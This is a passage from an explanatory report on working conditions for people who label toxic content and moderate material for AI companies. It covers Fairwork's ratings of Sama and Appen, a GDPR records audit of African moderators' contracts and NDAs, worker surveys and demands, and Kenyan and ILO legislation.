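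The fall from 5 to 3 does not necessarily mean conditions got worse. Fairwork gave credit for promises in 2023, but in 2025 it wanted policies that were already in place or commitments that had produced concrete improvements. It could not confirm seven of the original 24 commitments, and it does not list the seven.

The researchers also had much less access. Sama agreed to take part but did not allow visits to its offices or a survey of all its workers. Fairwork instead recruited through unions, worker organisations and social media, and interviewed 32 of the several dozen people who came forward. People with complaints may be more likely to respond, but workers may also be more candid when their employer doesn't know they are speaking. In 2023, one worker told the researchers that managers had stopped shouting because visitors were present.

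Mophat Okinyi of TCA and the Data Labelers Association helped find interviewees. TCA's commercial interests and his history with Sama may have given him a stake in the results, though outside reviewers checked the scores. His help suggests he saw some value in the assessment, but TCA does not appear to have published an opinion of Fairwork's ratings.

Neither score measures how well Sama protects people who label toxic content. The company left content moderation in March 2023, just before the first interviews. It received its point for safe conditions that year partly because its "ethics guild", an internal group that reviews new projects, had led it to reject some of them. Rejecting harmful work protects employees, but it doesn't show how Sama would treat them if it took such work again.

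### Appen's moderators

Appen's office in Imus, in the Philippines, is a better test because some of its workers were moderating explicit content during the assessment. Fairwork (2025) visited the office, surveyed 129 of about 1,400 workers and interviewed 14. Appen scored 4 but received no points for conditions.

During the assessment, Appen introduced a wellness programme for moderators, with ten extra days of paid leave a year, counselling, a mandatory mental-health seminar and a tool that blurs images. Managers acknowledged that workers must remove the blur when they can't judge an image through it. Moderators could ask to change projects, but many felt they had little choice about accepting assignments. One said the harm from the work appeared "in dreams, normal conversation, [and] chores". Counselling ended two weeks after a worker left, while UNI Global Union, an international federation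 of unions, recommends continuing it for at least 24 months and Google's wellness standards provide for six.

Working conditions across the office also counted against Appen. Some projects measured "tool time", the hours a worker spent actively submitting tasks, and counted anyone as idle after two minutes of inactivity. Workers on these projects felt unable to take their full paid breaks. When a client had no work, Appen could send people home without pay.

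Sama, which has no moderators, has the point for safe conditions, while Appen, which has moderators and a programme designed for them, does not. A client therefore can't tell from the scores where people could label toxic content most safely, and would have to read the assessments to find out.

Fairwork applied the revised rule to Tinkogroup, an Estonian company with about 55 contractors, most of them in Ukraine. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the company replaced informal arrangements with a written policy that includes exposure limits, warnings before tasks, access to psychological support and a right to refuse high-risk work. Fairwork calls this significant progress but says the policy's effect will depend on enforcement. It published no score for Tinkogroup.

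### Certification for AI developers

Fairwork has concluded that persuading suppliers one at a time isn't enough, because many problems come from the way the industry buys labour. It now encourages AI developers and other large buyers to write its standards into their supplier agreements, and offers to certify those that do. If OpenAI did this, for example, a living wage could become a condition of its supplier contracts.

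Fairwork's *Building Fair AI Supply Chains* describes two options. A company can buy a single audit, which identifies risks in its supply chain and produces an improvement plan, and receive the "Fairwork Onboard" award. Or it can also carry out the plan and undergo a follow-up evaluation, which can lead to "Fairwork Endorsed". A company can therefore receive the Onboard award for committing to improve working conditions, before it has improved them. In another description of the scheme, Fairwork grants this award before the audit, once the company has aligned its contracts and codes with the standards.

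The buyer appears to pay for audits, since Fairwork quotes companies a price based on the number of suppliers, their locations and the amount of work. But it took no money from Sama or Appen's platform for their ratings, which had German government funding. Audit reports remain confidential unless the buyer publishes them, so workers may never see what the auditors found about their own employer.

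Fairwork's certification page doesn't name any participating companies or indicate that a leading AI developer has joined. On its home page, Fairwork quotes one partner, McDonald's Germany, which has signed the Fairwork Pledge, a separate promise to support fairer platform work.

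## Have these standards protected people who label toxic content?

There is little evidence that they have. The main 2026 studies of Kenyan data workers don't compare people who work under one of these standards with similar people who don't, so they can't measure what a standard changed. They do suggest that many workers lacked the protections that toxic content calls for: a warning, a right to refuse, limits on exposure, lasting care and freedom to speak.

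### What five moderators found in their files

The best documentary evidence comes from *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), which Mophat Okinyi and Richard Mathenge of TCA co-wrote. Five moderators used European data-protection law to request their employment records. Three in Kenya wrote to Teleperformance, a Paris outsourcing company whose clients include TikTok and Meta, and two in Nigeria wrote to Sama.

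The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. The paper argues that the GDPR applies whenever personal data flows into or out of the European Union, wherever the person lives. Sama has an office in the Netherlands. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, but handed over some records after the workers pointed to the companies' European operations.

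The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance sent one worker a broken link and offered payslips through a portal that two workers could no longer log in to. It also said it had deleted records such as appraisals and attendance logs. Sama was more forthcoming, though one worker's non-disclosure agreement arrived without its second page, which contained clauses 4 to 11.

| Worker | Employer | Job title on paper | Contract or letter received | NDA received |
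|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teleperformance | Customer service representative (Swahili) | Appointment letter | No |
| 2 | Teleperformance | Unknown | None | No |
| 3 | Teleperformance | Customer service representative | Contract and offer letter | No |
| 4 | Sama | Content moderator | Contract and offer letter | Yes |
| 5 | Sama | Content moderator | Contract with a "scope of work" | Yes |

The audit is presented as a proof of concept, with no claim that five people represent the industry. The workers also chose which files to share and may have preferred damaging ones. But the wording comes from the companies' own documents, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

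A more serious limit is that these people moderated social media rather than labelling text to train an AI system. The two Sama moderators also earned more, at 60,000 shillings a month with allowances, about twice what junior labellers on the OpenAI project earned with their bonus for explicit material. The companies had answered by March 2025, so the documents can't show whether suppliers follow the code that OpenAI updated in October 2026.

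Tighanimine and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid a weakness in Fairwork's. They argue that Fairwork relied on Sama's voluntary cooperation for evidence about its contracts, and that it did not examine individual clauses or assess Teleperformance. The criticism is fair for the documents Fairwork used but weaker for its interviews, because in 2025 it found interviewees without Sama's help.

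### Warning and refusal

OpenAI's code and Google's wellness standards both require suppliers to warn recruits about distressing content. One Teleperformance worker in the audit was told when hired that the job was only translation, but then had to moderate content and train new staff. The only scope-of-work document, from Sama, does not use the words "content moderation". It describes the job as helping a community and handling "reports of potentially abusive content", and does not mention traumatic material or psychological risk. Sama did put "Content Moderator" in its offer letters, so recruits had some indication of the work.

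Daniel Motaung, the moderator whom Sama fired in 2019, makes a similar complaint in his lawsuit against Sama and Meta. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, *Kenya*, he alleges that job adverts gave no warning of the beheadings and child abuse he would see. Sama called his allegations "disappointing and inaccurate". Meta declined to comment directly on the case but has said it takes its responsibility to reviewers seriously.

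The audit reports no clause that lets a worker refuse distressing content. Teleperformance's contracts let managers change a worker's duties at their discretion, so a warning that was accurate at hiring may no longer be accurate later. Sama renewed one worker's contract for a year at a time, then for one week, then for three months. OpenAI's code forbids retaliation against people who decline unsafe tasks, but a supplier can retaliate by letting a short contract run out, and the worker would struggle to prove that this was the reason.

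### Exposure and care

Google's wellness standards limit sensitive content to five hours a day. In a five-day week of 45 hours, that would leave 20 hours for other work. The contracts in the audit require 45 to 48 hours a week, and the audit mentions no limit on how much of that time moderators can spend on harmful material. When teams were short-staffed, moderators had to stay until they had cleared every report, sometimes after public transport had stopped.

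Performance targets can make exposure worse. A former moderator told AlgorithmWatch, for *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), that his employer expected more tasks an hour and greater accuracy even when the material was disturbing. Another, from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to review posts about the war there, many of them ambiguous, which lowered his scores and bonus. AlgorithmWatch collected these accounts partly through a confidential survey but doesn't give the number of respondents, so they don't show how common such targets are. Such targets would go against both OpenAI's code and Fairwork's 2026 principles.

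There is less evidence on care. In July 2026 the Global Fairness Initiative, an American non-profit, published a report on data workers in East Africa. Its announcement, *GFI Report Exposes Systematic Labor Violations in Global Data Supply Chains* (2026), lists among the findings that workers see highly disturbing content with "little to no adequate mental health support". It also says that wages often fall below a living wage and that employers deliberately misclassify workers as contractors. The announcement gives no sample size, method or figures, and doesn't separate AI labelling from social-media moderation, so its allegation of poor care doesn't show how many labellers go without it.

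Sama's NDAs require confidentiality for five years after the job ends, far longer than the six months of support that Google's standards guarantee.

Thirty former Meta moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) over alleged trauma and exploitation, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

### Freedom to speak

Under Sama's NDAs, information about employees and anything related to the company's operations is confidential. The paper interprets this as stopping workers from discussing their own hours, tasks and performance standards, which they would need to do to organise a union. Sama can also ask a court to order a worker to stay silent. Neither worker received a copy of the agreement when they were hired, so they couldn't easily check what it prohibited.

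An NDA this broad would probably fail Fairwork's current rule on NDAs. The audit reports no case of Sama enforcing an NDA, and the agreements haven't stopped several former employees from speaking publicly.

Fear of dismissal may be just as effective. Organisers of the African Content Moderators Union told The Japan Times (2023) that some members were afraid of losing their jobs if their membership became known. In a companion study, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues' *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2026), the union's five leaders, including Okinyi and Mathenge, claim that the way they lost their jobs fits a pattern of retaliation for their advocacy. One lost his job moderating TikTok while he was campaigning. Two others lost theirs when a project moved from Sama to another company, which could explain their dismissal without retaliation.

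### Conditions in data work generally

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports preliminary results, based on 57 responses, from a survey of Kenyan data workers that the foundation ran with the Data Labelers Association. The association recruited respondents through its own channels, and many were worried about layoffs at the time, so the sample may overrepresent workers with grievances.

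Among the respondents, 94% of women and 72% of men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men and no women earned WageIndicator's "living tariff", a living wage that also covers the costs of self-employment, such as internet access and insurance. Women earned an average of about 21,800 shillings in the previous month and men about 26,100, without adjustment for hours. Women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month.

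Six in ten respondents to WageIndicator's survey found the work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten were worried about their future. The survey doesn't separate people who label toxic content from those who tag photographs, so its figures don't show how much of the exhaustion comes from the material. Most respondents earned at least the legal minimum, which is all that OpenAI's and Google's codes require, but many of their jobs would probably not meet the Partnership on AI's living-wage rule.

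### What workers ask for

Data workers from Kenya and Germany drew up eight joint demands at a meeting in Nairobi, which SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* sets out. The participants included founders of the African Content Moderators Union, members of the Data Labelers Association and German works councillors. Some demands go well beyond the voluntary standards:

- Contracts must describe the content explicitly and drop the phrase "any other duties".
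- Companies must abolish NDAs that stop workers from discussing their work and conditions.
- Independent, registered clinicians must be available around the clock, and support must continue on request after a worker leaves.
- Employers must assess each person's tolerance for extreme content before the job begins and throughout it.
- Technology companies must moderate content in-house, under long-term contracts directly with the workers.

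The workers want each company to get independent expert advice on safeguards and act on it without delay, but they don't ask for a maximum number of hours. They also demand direct contracts, which would remove the outsourcing company and leave little room for an agency like TCA's if it employed moderators on a client's behalf.

African Tech Workers Rising, a campaign that the union federation UNI Global Union supports, is seeking a binding agreement across the sector that commits technology companies to living wages, safe jobs and the right to organise, according to UNI Global Union's *Organizing for justice in the digital supply chain*. Unlike a supplier code, such an agreement would place duties on the companies buying the work that they couldn't rewrite alone.

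TCA is not known to have commented on the Partnership on AI's guidance or on any supplier code, and the audit discusses neither. In the companion study, TCA's founders and their co-authors acknowledge that Sama's managers engaged with Fairwork's findings, but argue that continuing lawsuits and protests show the problems persist.

### The case for voluntary standards

Voluntary standards have changed some companies' policies without new legislation. Sama raised its base salaries after Fairwork's first assessment, and Appen gave its moderators extra leave during another. Pressure from clients can work too. Pidoux and colleagues, who are critical of the industry, cite research suggesting that outsourcing companies can improve conditions when a third party, particularly a client, intervenes.

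Workers can also cite a published rule. A moderator whose supplier works for OpenAI can now point to a written requirement for breaks and confidential support, and can report a breach anonymously. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Joan Kinyua, the president of the Data Labelers Association, highlights "name and shame" campaigns as a way to hold companies accountable where laws have failed. A code can also cover suppliers in Kenya and the Philippines at once, although the GDPR audit shows that binding law can sometimes cross borders too.

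The workers who most need these advantages have the hardest time using them. A worker can't complain to the client without knowing who the client is, and Mercy, the Kenyan worker in Coda Story's account, didn't know. Workers on short contracts take a risk whenever they complain, and on a small team even an anonymous complaint is risky. An anonymous channel would help more if the buyer also checked whose contracts the supplier didn't renew.

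The buyer can also end the contract. Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi after Meta did so, as Capital FM reported in *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried to persuade the client to keep the work there. Ending a contract is also the strongest penalty a buyer has for a breach of its code, but workers can then lose the jobs the code was meant to improve. Compensation would be a better remedy for them, as would a duty on the buyer to pay for fixing the problems before it leaves.

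### What binding law adds

Kenyan courts have made it harder for buyers to pass all responsibility to suppliers. More than 180 moderators sued Meta. The company argued that it didn't employ them or operate in Kenya, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear their claims, according to allAfrica's *The Algorithm Increases Harmful Content's Reach*. The court did not decide whether Meta is liable.

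The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, now in parliament, could narrow that route. Kenyans.co.ke describes part of it as an attempt to stop workers from suing technology companies. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Cheruiyot, said the bill would make Kenya more attractive to investors while respecting the country's labour laws. Other parts of the bill could help workers against a supplier. Outsourcing companies could not avoid accountability by claiming that someone else benefits from the work, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*. The majority leader of the National Assembly said that clause 10 would also recognise remote workers in outsourcing as employees, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports.

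In *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026), labour leaders said the bill would shield multinational technology companies and was unclear about people who work for outsourcing firms. In June 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge by 36 digital workers as premature because parliament had not yet passed the bill. In July the bill was at second reading in the National Assembly.

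The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, finished negotiating a treaty on platform work in June 2026. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers both employed and self-employed platform workers. Countries that ratify it must give these workers the right to see their personal data, which would let some of them make a request like the GDPR one under their own country's law. They must also let workers leave a situation that they reasonably believe poses "an imminent and serious danger" to life or health, without undue consequences.

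That right may not fit the gradual harm that toxic content can do, and the convention sets no specific limits on exposure to such content. The convention defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making to organise work for clients. A cloudwork platform such as Remotasks would probably qualify, but an outsourcing company whose managers assign the work might not. The convention will come into force a year after two countries ratify it, so no earlier than June 2027, and will bind only the countries that ratify it.
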